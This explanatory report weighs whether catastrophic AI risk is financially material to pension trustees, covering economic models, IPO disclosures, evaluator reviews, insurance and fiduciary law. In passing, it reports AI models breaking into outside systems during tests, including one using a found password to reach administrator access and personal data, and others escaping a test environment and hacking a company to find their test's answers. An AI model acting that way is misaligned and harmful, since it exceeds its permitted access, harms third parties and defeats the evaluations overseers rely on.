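Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, modeled society's trade-off between AI-driven growth and the risk of human extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In a simple version of his model, AI raises consumption by a rate *g* each year and carries a yearly chance *δ* of extinction. People should keep using it as long as *g* is greater than *δ × v*, where *v* is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones takes *v* to be about 6 in the United States today. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, *δ × v* is 6%, which is less than 10%, so people should keep using AI.

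People should not use AI forever, because *v* rises as they get richer and have more to lose. How fast it rises depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. If *γ* is 1, people should use AI for 40 years, by which time they consume about 55 times as much and have faced a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four or five years, at a cumulative risk of about 4%. People who agree about the size of the risk can therefore disagree about whether to take it.

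In a later study, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimated how much it would be worth spending to reduce the risk. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most of the scenarios he modeled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, Jones noted in an earlier draft that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during Covid-19 in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

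*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compared scenarios with different growth rates and risks and also concluded that society spends far too little on AI safety. It took the growth rates as given, so its model cannot show how fast AI should develop.

Most of the loss in these calculations is the value people put on staying alive, which the nurse's trustees can't count. Jones's figures strongly support public spending on safety but give a trustee very little help in choosing shares.

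### What a trustee can learn from market prices

If the risk of extinction lowers the value of every share by the same proportion, comparing share prices cannot show how likely extinction is. Traders also have little reason to bet on extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings. A high price for AI shares is therefore not evidence that investors think AI is safe.

Interest rates are a better place to look. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued this in 2023, first in an essay and then in a working paper. In the standard model, the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate is roughly

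*r = ρ + δ + γg*

where *ρ* is people's impatience and the other letters mean what they do in Jones's model. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and *γ* of 1, the rate is 3%. If people expect AI to raise growth to 10%, they feel less need to save and the rate goes to 11%. If they instead expect a 5% yearly chance of extinction, they would rather spend now, and the rate goes to 8%. Either belief should push rates up, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, set out formally.

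Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argued that either advanced AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect what investors know. It was impossible to tell which from the rates alone. Three years later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research, which fits poorly with a long wait.

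*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticizes the theory on the grounds that economic growth "is not really one thing". People who expect AI to bring treatments that nobody can buy yet might save more to afford them, which would lower rates. The theory's claim about extinction is also harder to test than its claim about growth. Economists can compare countries with different growth prospects, but they have no bond yields from a country that expected to be wiped out.

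High AI share prices can also mislead, because they may partly reflect fear of AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), by an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models AI shares as insurance. In the model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but cuts the typical household's by a quarter, because the owners of private AI companies take most of the gains. Households buy listed AI shares as partial protection. If the chance of such a leap is 1% a year, AI shares in the model cost roughly twice as much relative to their dividends as other shares do.

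Extinction risk shrinks that premium in Chen's model. AI shares pay best after a huge leap in AI, but everyone dies in some of the scenarios where the leap happens. This is the exception to the result from the two portfolios. If A's extra return comes mostly from a boom that might kill everyone, investors would not survive to collect part of it, so B looks relatively better. The size of the effect is uncertain. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen says in the preface that its proposition on blocking AI development is wrong as written.

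Prices are more useful for lesser disasters. For instance, the price of options that pay out in a crash shows how much investors fear a crash, but not whether they fear one caused by an engineered virus or by the end of an AI bubble. A developer's share price reflects only the harm that falls on the developer. If a company worth $1 trillion does $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders lose at most $1 trillion through those shares, and the rest falls on other people and on the other companies in the shareholders' pension funds.

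### Filings and outside evaluators

A trustee who wanted to record that AI risk is financially material could start with AI companies' own disclosures. Federal rules require a company selling shares to describe the material factors that make the investment risky. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's section on these factors runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing, and includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened someone's personal information.

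The length of the list proves little. Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect the company from lawsuits, and Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, says in CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. Some readers think Anthropic played the danger down. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and treats problems with its models' aims as routine.

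Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, calls for a second prospectus that covers the risks to everyone else. A pension fund that owns the whole market needs that information too, because harm to everyone else would also hurt most of the companies in its portfolio.

The most useful disclosures for a trustee may be the routine ones about contracts. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. If regulators halted Anthropic's main model after an accident, income would stop but the payments would still be due. Missing one payment could trigger defaults on other agreements. A trustee can see that this risk is material to the share price without having a view about rogue AI.

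Outside evaluators can check what developers say. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models would pursue harmful aims in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR's researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that "low" was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their assessment gives a long-term investor little reassurance, because that reassurance will weaken as the models improve.

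The reviewers also worked under constraints. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. METR got much more access for its November work but less freedom to publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk.

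Investors have less information for comparing companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the danger of AI agents going rogue inside the companies that build them. But evaluators give ratings in words such as "low", which a trustee can't enter into the portfolio calculation.

### Insurers

Insurers specialize in pricing risk, so their reluctance to cover catastrophic AI losses is some of the best evidence a trustee could cite that these losses are a financial risk. Anthropic says in its filing that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. The company adds that a severe AI incident could be too large or too unfamiliar for the entire insurance industry to cover, according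 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Its insurance has already failed to fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also promised to cover some other parties' losses without any upper limit, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Shareholders bear any losses that insurers don't cover, until the company runs out of money.

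The gap extends well beyond AI developers to many of the companies in an ordinary share index. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that insurers have been adding clauses that exclude AI losses to general liability and professional policies, and that most affected businesses have not checked whether they are still covered. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

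Still, an exclusion suggests that insurers cannot estimate a risk, not that they think it is high. They excluded terrorism after September 11, when nobody could say how likely another attack was. Many of the AI losses they want to avoid are also ordinary, such as those from a chatbot giving a customer bad advice. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) treats the retreat as a market failure and proposes four government measures to build an AI insurance market.

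### The case against materiality

Estimates of the probability vary widely. In September an Anthropic researcher put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Jones wrote only that many experts put the catastrophic risk over the next decade at 0.3% or more. A trustee needs a different figure, the yearly chance of a disaster that damages markets but leaves them functioning. The debate about AI has centered on extinction, which barely affects portfolio choice.

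Nobody has loss data for catastrophic AI risk either. Car insurers work from millions of claims, and flood modelers have decades of records. The closest equivalent for frontier AI is a series of break-ins, made public in July, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to their own test. Those break-ins would barely have affected the value of a fund that owned the whole market.

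The gains, by contrast, already show up in accounts. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and about $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. A saver who held B instead of A for 25 years without a disaster would retire with 37% less money. Chen's argument also favors AI shares, because a worker who fears losing her job to AI has a reason to own them.

These are good objections to selling, but a trustee who does not know the probability of a catastrophe cannot rule out that it is large enough to matter.

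### Does frontier safety belong in ordinary diligence?

Angelo Calvello, a consultant and trustee of the Woodridge Police Pension Fund, argues in a column for Institutional Investor that catastrophic AI risk counts as a financial risk. He writes that asset owners demand audited accounts from borrowers and stress tests from quantitative funds, but almost never ask how an AI company keeps its models under control. He calls frontier AI safety a material and "unpriced" risk, and suggests that failing to examine it may be a breach of fiduciary duty.

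His proposed questions are sensible and easy to ask. He would ask a private equity firm which safety controls its companies have, who outside the company can verify them, how fast the fund would learn of a failure, what the fund could lose if the AI harms someone else, and whether anyone has ever used the authority to halt a release. The July incidents support him. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organizations, and two of those organizations didn't know until Anthropic told them.

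The comparison with credit is weaker. A lender can set an interest rate by using a long history of defaults to interpret a borrower's accounts. An investor who asks about safety learns whether the company is careful, but has no such history to calculate what that care is worth. Calvello admits that investors cannot get anything like audited accounts of how a model behaves under stress.

He also says that asset owners need not settle how likely or severe the danger is. But a risk's materiality depends on its likelihood and severity, so he can't establish materiality without them. His argument works better as a case for asking about both. To ask, a trustee needs only a reasonable suspicion that the answers could matter, and the filings and METR's reviews provide grounds for one.

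Calvello has not shown that market prices leave out the risk. Anthropic published 93 pages of warnings before it could sell any shares to the public, and courts generally let fiduciaries rely on the market price of a listed share. His argument is stronger for private funds, whose investors know only what the managers choose to tell them.

Calvello says hardly any trustees ask such questions, so a court that compared a trustee with their peers would probably not find a breach today. A trustee who did start asking might also ask how long the company could keep paying for its computing power if regulators switched off its best model, a question missing from Calvello's list.

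## Does owning the whole market create a duty to restrain one company?

If an AI disaster wrecked the economy, selling AI shares beforehand would protect only part of the nurse's pension. Large investors can instead use their shares in an AI company to press it to slow down, accepting a loss on those shares to make everything else they own safer. Several law professors and investors think fiduciary law already allows this, and a few think it requires it.

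### An investor who owns everything

A shareholder who owns only a chemical company gains when it dumps waste cheaply in a river. A pension fund that also owns shares in the fishery and the waterworks downstream loses money on those shares. Economists call a cost that one company imposes on others an externality. Under the theory of universal ownership, a very large, diversified investor should want to reduce externalities because so many fall inside its own portfolio. Investors apply this theory through system-level stewardship, using votes, engagement and lobbying to reduce risks to the whole economy, even at a cost to one company they hold.

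Gosling (2024), in *Universal Owners and Climate Change*, traces the idea to Robert Monks and Nell Minow, two American shareholder activists. In 1996 they argued that a pension fund could take an interest in pollution and retraining, which the owner of a single company would reject as costs its competitors did not bear. In 2000 James Hawley and Andrew Williams wrote that a universal owner in effect owns the economy and so "bears the costs of any shortfall in economic efficiency". Hawley returned to the subject in 2021 with Jon Lukomnik, and they recommended what they call beta activism. Investors who lower a risk to the whole market, they argue, should see all share prices rise. Their list of such risks includes climate change, mining safety and artificial intelligence. (Gosling objects to the name, since beta measures how a share moves relative to the market, and the market's own beta is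 always 1.)

In *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2021), Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University, illustrates the theory with an example in which BlackRock forces Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%. Their shares fall by 20%, which costs BlackRock's portfolio $6.3 billion. Using a standard model of climate and the economy, she estimates that the cut would spare the portfolio $9.7 billion of climate damage, leaving it $3.4 billion ahead.

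Jeffrey Gordon of Columbia Law School starts instead from the theory of diversification. If Burger King takes customers from McDonald's, a fund that owns both is no better off. In *Systematic Stewardship* (2022), he therefore argues that diversified funds should focus on systematic risk, above all climate change and financial crises. His main example is a very large bank that an activist investor is urging to take bigger risks. The bank's shareholders keep the gains and can lose no more than their stake. But a fund that owns the whole market also owns the other companies whose shares fall if the bank collapses, as Lehman Brothers did in 2008, so Gordon says it should vote against the activist.

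Gordon concedes that his theory fits a bank better than an oil company, because no single oil company could set off a market-wide shock. An AI developer whose model disabled a national power grid would be more like Lehman Brothers in this respect.

### Duty or permission?

Gordon makes the boldest legal claim, calling systematic stewardship an "obligation from a beneficiary point of view". He says that pension managers who ignore systematic risk fall short of their goal of maximizing risk-adjusted returns. He also sees no conflict with ERISA's exclusive-benefit rule, because members gain from a safer portfolio. But the obligation is light, since he would have index funds mostly react to other shareholders' proposals because their low fees leave little money for campaigns.

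Condon makes a weaker claim. She finds it "arguable" that pension funds must internalize externalities, because all their members share one pool of investments. Most of her article explains why investors would want to internalize them.

*A Legal Framework for Impact*, a 2021 report by the law firm Freshfields for UNEP FI, covers 11 jurisdictions, including the United States, Britain and the European Union. It concluded that investors who find a sustainability problem threatening their financial goals will generally have to consider what they can do about it. Whether they must then act depends on what they find. One of the report's options for reform is to let investors pursue sustainability goals as long as financial returns come first.

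Gosling accepts that a trustee may manage for the portfolio as a whole and not for each company in it, but he sets two conditions. There must be credible evidence that reducing a risk would improve the portfolio's risk-adjusted returns, and investors must have tools to reduce it without exposing their clients to excessive costs. He applied these conditions to the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C and found problems with each, because nobody can be sure the goal is financially optimal and investors have little power to achieve it.

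Walkate and Stewart (*In the Line of Duty*, 2024) reached a similar view in research for the World Bank, after about 30 interviews with investors, lawyers and others. They write that existing law would already allow or even require action if a risk were clearly material and investors could do something about it. They think it "exceptionally unlikely" that the law will come to demand action from investors who face no credible risk or have no effective tools.

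On all of these accounts except perhaps Gordon's, owning the whole market does not by itself give a trustee a duty to restrain any company. She would also need reason to think that restraint would work and be worth the cost.

### What caution must achieve to pay for itself

Suppose an AI company makes up a share *w* of a fund's portfolio, and a delay to its next model costs it a fraction *c* of its value. The fund loses *c × w*. The delay also lowers by Δ*p* the chance of a disaster that would destroy a fraction *d* of everything else the fund owns. The fund gains if

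*Δp × d × (1 − w) > c × w*

In a hypothetical example, the company is 2% of the fund's portfolio, the delay costs the company 10% of its value, and the disaster would destroy 30% of the rest of the portfolio. The delay would then cost the fund 0.2% of its assets, and the disaster would cost it 29.4% through its other holdings. For the fund to break even, the delay must lower the chance of disaster by about 0.7 percentage points (0.002 / 0.294).

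| Illustrative case (disaster destroys 30% of other holdings) | Reduction needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One company, 2% of the portfolio, loses 10% | 0.7 |
| The same, and other holdings lose 0.1% | 1.0 |
| The same as the first case, but rivals undo half the safety gain | 1.4 |
| All AI companies, 10% of the portfolio, lose 10% | 3.7 |

The second row accounts for the other companies in the portfolio getting a better AI model later than they otherwise would. In the third, the company has to achieve a reduction of 1.4 points for 0.7 to remain after its rivals respond.

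Some adjustments favor caution. The disaster would probably ruin the developer too, which lowers the threshold slightly. If members are risk-averse, the 0.7 points fall to about 0.6.

Whether a 0.7-point reduction is large depends on the starting risk. If that risk is 0.3%, the low end of the estimates Jones cites for the next decade, no delay could be worthwhile in this example, even one that removed the risk completely. A trustee who puts the risk at 10% needs the delay to remove only about a fifteenth of it.

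After *Hughes*, a court would probably have to accept either trustee's vote as reasonable, so the formula supports a permission better than it supports a duty.

### When rivals carry on

*Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs* (2023), by New York University law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, challenges an assumption behind Condon's example. If Exxon pumps less oil, Saudi Aramco or any of about 9,000 independent American producers can pump more. BlackRock's gain disappears if their extra output cancels more than 35% of the benefit of Exxon's cut. One study the paper cites estimated that other producers would replace around half. At that rate, the $3.4 billion gain in Condon's example becomes a loss of about $1.5 billion.

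An AI company that delays a model will lose customers to competitors. A universal owner probably owns those competitors too, so it would recover some of the loss. But the danger moves with the customers, and the chance of a disaster could rise if the competitors are less careful.

Some kinds of caution avoid this problem. Kahan and Rock give the example of energy-efficient windows in Exxon's offices, which would lower its profits without giving other oil companies a chance to take its business. An AI company could likewise guard its models better against theft, or pay outside experts to look for dangerous behavior, without changing its product or delaying its release. Investors who want to reduce systematic risk have a stronger case for requesting these measures than for asking one company to delay alone.

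Investors can also free-ride on each other. In the first row of the table, a delay that lowered the risk by one percentage point would leave a $100 billion fund about $94 million better off. If the fund's campaign had a 1% chance of bringing about the delay, the expected gain would be less than $1 million, so a $2 million campaign would be a poor use of members' money, even though all the funds together would gain far more than that. Voting on someone else's proposal costs almost nothing, so Gordon's reactive version is easier to defend than a duty to campaign.

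### One manager, many clients

The three big index managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, hold much of the power to vote shares but own few of the shares they vote. When the portfolio rises, they earn a slightly larger fee. If a manager with $10 trillion charged 0.05% a year and its clients gained the same 0.094% from the delay, the clients would be $9.4 billion richer and the manager would collect about $4.7 million more a year. Kahan and Rock think even small fee increases can matter to companies of this size, but conflicting incentives may outweigh them.

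These managers also run funds with opposite interests. In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023), Roberto Tallarita, then at Harvard Law School, simulated a cut in emissions that takes $1 trillion from oil companies and adds $1.2 trillion to all others. Among the big three's index funds with the twenty largest stakes in Exxon, Vanguard's and BlackRock's gained overall, but State Street's lost because its energy fund lost $4.2 billion while its S&P 500 fund gained only $2.6 billion. A manager owes duties to the investors in each fund and can't make one group pay for another's benefit.

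The same managers would face conflicting interests over AI. A fund that held only AI companies would have no other holdings to protect, so the left side of the formula would be zero and no reduction in risk could justify the delay. Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, doubts that even diversified investors who care only about money would want their index managers to try to restrain one company for the sake of the portfolio, given the practical obstacles and the other tools available.

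Gosling replies by looking at asset owners, such as pension and sovereign funds, instead of the managers they hire. The nurse's trustees owe duties to one set of members and can tell a manager how to vote, at least where the plan has its own account. This answers much of Tallarita's objection, but members' interests still conflict, since an 85-year-old retiree has less to lose from a disaster in 2045 than a 30-year-old nurse. Condon sees that difference as a reason for caution. In a March 2025 lecture reported by ECGI, a research network on corporate governance, she noted that trustees are not allowed to favor members who will draw their pensions soon over those who will draw them much later.

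### Can shareholders make a company hold back?

Many of the companies that a universal owner would want to restrain have a dominant shareholder who can ignore it. Tallarita examined 253 coal, oil and gas companies in a broad global index. Companies in which insiders own more than 5% of the shares make up two-thirds of that group by weight. Outside the United States, Canada and Britain, companies in which insiders own more than 20% make up 94% of the weight. Frontier AI presents the same difficulty. Alphabet's founders and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg hold most of the votes at their companies, and Anthropic's co-founders have a narrow majority of its general vote.

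Outside shareholders who have the votes may use them to delay a model for the sake of their other investments. But the directors who carry out the delay must still serve their own company, including shareholders who own nothing else. Kahan and Rock call this corporate law's single-firm focus and warn that directors could face liability for sacrificing the company to its investors' other holdings. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Delaware court held that directors owe their duty to their own company, not to diversified investors' portfolios.

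In *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon (2023) replies to Kahan and Rock that boards already favor some shareholders over others. He cites *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971), in which a parent company drew large dividends out of a subsidiary that could have used the money to look for oil. The Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess informed, disinterested, good-faith decisions by directors. Gordon reasons that because most large companies today belong mainly to diversified investors, directors may run them with those investors in mind, and nobody who buys the shares can claim to be surprised.

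One weakness of the analogy is that every shareholder in Sinclair's subsidiary received the dividends in proportion to their shares, whereas a founder with all her money in an AI company gets nothing when a delay protects someone else's supermarket shares.

Gordon makes a better argument in the same reply. He says a board may choose the period over which it measures success, and could reasonably believe that a disaster would ruin its own company along with the rest of the economy. Directors who act on that belief don't need to justify their decision by reference to their shareholders' portfolios. Gordon also asks whether his critics want to leave preventing financial catastrophe entirely to the Federal Reserve.

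In *Fiduciary Deadlock*, Tallarita argues that managing for the portfolio creates a conflict between the duties of fund managers to their investors, of directors to shareholders and of controlling shareholders to the minority. He sees no way out except to give up the idea.

Critics of system-level stewardship often prefer lobbying. Walkate and Stewart think worried investors can do no better than press governments for better policy, and Gosling recommends the same alongside realistic requests to companies. A law that slowed every developer would solve the problem of rivals, but it would cost a diversified fund much more, as the last row of the table shows. The law would have to cut the risk by 3.7 points before a fund with 10% of its money in AI companies came out ahead.

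Tallarita also worries that voters who believe index funds are dealing with climate change may be less willing to support costly regulation, in which case the funds would have done harm. The same could happen if AI companies and politicians pointed to investor pressure as a reason not to regulate AI.

### The antitrust problem

Investors could overcome the problems of rivals and free riders by acting together, but competition law makes this risky. When several owners press an industry to produce less, prices rise, and an outsider can't easily tell whether they wanted to prevent harm or to make money. Kahan and Rock warn that investors may face accusations of joining "climate cartels". Republican state attorneys general have since sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of colluding to limit coal production. According to ECGI, Condon said in her lecture that the claims might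 fail in court but had already discouraged investors from pressing companies. In August 2025 a federal judge in Texas let most of the case go ahead.

Gordon argues that systematic stewardship differs from a cartel because each manager would make its own decisions, and because the public would gain from avoiding a disaster that would hurt consumers as well as shareholders. Independent decision-making is a useful defense for a fund that votes by itself, but the public benefit may not persuade a court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Investors who jointly agreed to slow the leading AI developers could expect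 a similar answer.

### How AI differs from oil

Cambridge researchers Kemp, Belfield and colleagues (2024) extend the argument beyond climate in *Financing Our Final Hour*. They list universal ownership among the reasons for institutional investors to reduce global catastrophic risks, including those from nuclear weapons and advanced AI. They define catastrophes as events ranging from the death of 10% to 25% of humanity to extinction. They find "compelling grounds" for investors to act, but the duties they describe are largely ethical, and they treat universal ownership as a motive. They found only one relevant piece on corporate governance or business ethics in a sample of 15,000 papers on such risks.

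Kemp and colleagues stress that few companies are behind each danger. Fewer than 30 private companies underpin the world's nuclear weapons, and 39 of 72 projects to build human-level AI were inside companies. Far fewer companies are at the frontier of AI, so investors would have to persuade only a handful of boards to influence them. Oil, by contrast, has thousands of producers, many of them state-owned. If only one or two companies had a dangerous capability, caution at those companies would reduce the risk directly, at least until others caught up.

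AI also suits the theory better than climate change does, because the danger may come sooner. Tallarita gives the stock market's heavy discounting of the distant future as one reason not to rely on investors for climate policy. He imagines a fund that owns 1% of the world economy and could pay now for a $1 trillion benefit in 2150. The fund would pay up to $809 million at a 2% discount rate, but no more than $2 million at 7%, which is closer to the rate investors use. If the same benefit arrived in ten years, the fund would pay about $8.2 billion at 2% and still about $5.1 billion at 7%.

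Diversified owners, however, profit from AI in a way they do not from a warmer climate. They own the developers, chipmakers and cloud companies, and the banks and retailers that hope to cut costs with AI. If a delay lowered the value of everything else in the portfolio by 0.5% instead of 0.1%, the threshold in the second row of the table would rise from 1.0 to 2.3 points. A universal owner who believed the optimistic forecasts for AI might want the company to go faster.

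Some of the harm people fear from AI would not lower the value of a portfolio. Kahan and Rock note that universal owners own businesses at most, and have no financial reason to prevent harm that falls only on individuals. A technology that made millions of workers redundant could raise the value of the companies that had employed them.

Kemp and colleagues advise investors to consider any risk that is plausible on current scientific knowledge, without setting a minimum probability. That is sensible advice about what to study, but a pension trustee deciding whether to give up returns also needs some estimate of how much the risk would fall. Without one, she can't tell whether her members would gain.

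### A compact of asset owners

The most developed proposal came in 2026 from Alex Friedman, co-founder of Novata, which collects sustainability data for private investors. In the Irish Examiner article *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda*, he argues that large owners of capital should act because governments will not coordinate on AI and companies cannot restrain themselves under competition. Sovereign funds, public pension funds and endowments would sign a compact that makes existential risk a binding category in how they govern their investments. Companies and asset managers that wanted their money would have to meet defined standards of AI oversight.

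The members would first agree on measurements and require every manager they hire to report them. A neutral nonprofit would pool the results, remove the names and publish benchmarks, so each fund could compare its exposure with its peers'. Members would publish their own results, with independent verification above certain thresholds. Companies in high-risk fields would have to pass independent safety audits before they could raise money from members.

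Friedman's precedents include the Sullivan Principles of 1977, through which investors pressed American companies in South Africa over labor and civil rights, and the Carbon Disclosure Project, which began with investors asking for comparable climate data. He treats the compact as a matter of financial risk, and says a fund that refuses to measure its exposure "is not avoiding ideology; it is avoiding its job". This comes close to claiming a duty, but the argument is fairly modest because it concerns only measuring exposure. Common measurements would help trustees who do not know how much of their fund depends on AI.

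He overstates the funds' power. He compares the more than $75 trillion they manage to 70% of world GDP, then describes them as owners of a majority of the world economy. But GDP measures one year's output, and the world's total wealth is several times larger. AI companies can also raise money elsewhere, as Anthropic's share sale in November showed.

Friedman also says the compact carries no antitrust risk, because it would work like the Insurance Services Office, a nonprofit that American insurers set up in 1971 to pool data on losses. That comparison fits the benchmarks, but an agreement to withhold money from companies that fail an audit looks more like a boycott. The insurance office was a defendant in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), in which nineteen states accused insurers of using boycotts to narrow standard liability policies. The Supreme Court allowed part of the case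 to continue.

American pension trustees may pay for better data about their own risks, but they could hardly promise in advance to refuse shares in any company that failed an audit, because they would have to justify each refusal at the time by their own members' interests.

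## Have courts ever forced investors or directors to act on climate risk?

Pension members have sued their funds for neglecting the danger climate change poses to the whole economy. A member worried about AI would make the same basic complaint, that the risk is financial and the trustees did not take it seriously. In the main cases up to late 2026, no court had found that a pension fund or a company's board broke a fiduciary duty by doing too little about climate risk. The clearest finding of breach, in *Spence*, was against fiduciaries who had let a fund manager do too much about it.

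### The Rest settlement

Mark McVeigh, a member of the Australian pension fund Rest, asked how it managed the financial risks of climate change and was unhappy with the answer (Environmental Defenders Office, 2020). He sued in the Federal Court in 2018, arguing that Rest had not given him the information that Australian law entitles members to have so they can judge a fund's management and financial condition. He also argued that the trustee had failed to act with care, skill and diligence and in members' best interests. According to Hall & Wilcox's *Super fund Rest settles 'groundbreaking' lawsuit over climate change risk*, McVeigh claimed that a prudent trustee would have made its investment managers compile and disclose their climate risks.

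The parties settled just before the hearing, which was due on November 2, 2020. In Rest's *McVeigh Settlement Statement* (2020), the fund called climate change "a material, direct and current financial risk" and made several commitments. It would:

- aim for a net-zero carbon footprint by 2050;
- test its investment strategy against at least two climate scenarios, one of them with warming below 2°C;
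- publish its holdings and report on its progress;
- check how its managers handle climate risk;
- actively consider every climate resolution put to shareholders of the companies it owned.

Most of these commitments are about process. Rest did not agree to sell any investments, and the net-zero target is a long-term objective, so a member would struggle to show that the fund had missed it in any particular year.

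The settlement binds only McVeigh and Rest. The judge did not rule that prudence required climate scenarios, a ruling lawyers could have cited against every other Australian trustee. In an earlier decision on costs, he had called the dispute "moderately complex", according to the Canada Climate Law Initiative's *Canada Pension Plan Investment Board sued by beneficiaries* (2026). Rest's description of climate risk is only one fund's view of its own portfolio, but it gave members of other funds a text to quote. Within weeks, EDO had published guidance on how they could request the same information.

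### Two English claims, three days apart

In England, law professor Ewan McGaughey and fellow academic Neil Davies sued the directors of the trustee company of the Universities Superannuation Scheme, the main pension fund for British universities. They objected to cuts of roughly 30% in members' pensions and to the lack of a plan for selling fossil-fuel investments (McGaughey 2025, *Fossil fuel divestment, directors' duties, and derivative claims*).

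The claimants brought a derivative claim, a lawsuit on the trustee company's behalf against its own directors, which is normally a tool for shareholders. On July 21, 2023, the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal on every ground. The claimants had not shown that the company had suffered a loss or that the directors had profited at its expense. The judges regarded the case as a challenge to the fund's investment policy, which members should have brought directly, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *McGaughey & Davies v. Universities Superannuation Scheme Limited*. They did not decide whether a direct challenge would have succeeded.

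The High Court rejected the second claim on July 24. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity that owned 27 shares in Shell, wanted to sue Shell's directors on the company's behalf. The case concerned directors' duties to their company rather than a fund's duties to its members. British company law requires directors to promote the company's success in good faith and to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. ClientEarth said Shell's board had broken both duties by adopting a weak plan for moving away from fossil fuels. It also asked the court to recognize more specific duties about climate risk.

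A shareholder needs the court's permission to continue such a claim, and Mr Justice Trower refused it. He thought the specific duties ClientEarth proposed were too vague, and inconsistent with a law that leaves directors to weigh competing considerations. There was no generally accepted method for Shell to reach its climate targets, so he could not say that no reasonable board would have chosen Shell's approach. ClientEarth's main evidence came from one of its own lawyers, not an independent expert. ClientEarth's tiny shareholding also made the judge doubt that the charity was suing for Shell's benefit. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal that November.

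In both cases, the legal duties were arguably broad enough to cover climate risk. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2023) treated the Shell decision as a similar setback for such litigation. A shareholder asking an English judge to review an AI developer's safety plan would have a harder time than ClientEarth, because experts disagree more about how to make AI safe than about how to cut emissions.

ClientEarth won a case in Poland in 2019, when a court in Poznań declared invalid a shareholder resolution approving a new coal plant for the utility Enea. The ruling cancelled one vote but did not establish a general duty to manage climate risk. In the Netherlands, a court ordered Shell in 2021 to cut its emissions, but an appeal court overturned the order in 2024. The claimants relied on a duty of care to the public, not a fiduciary duty.

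### A coal promise in Korea

In February 2024, 35 members of South Korea's National Pension Service sued its chief executive, a director and an auditor. The fund had announced in 2021 that it would phase out coal, yet it kept its investment in KEPCO, the state-controlled electricity company. The members asked for 20.5 million won, about $15,000, for financial losses and harm to their health.

The Seoul Central District Court dismissed the claim in June 2025. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Kim Min et al. v. Kim Tae-Hyun et al*, the court found that the coal announcement was a policy statement that created no specific legal obligations, that the executives had broad discretion, and that the members had not proved any loss. But the court also said executives might be liable for breach if their decisions had in effect nullified the coal promise, or if they had invested despite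 foreseeable losses to the fund.

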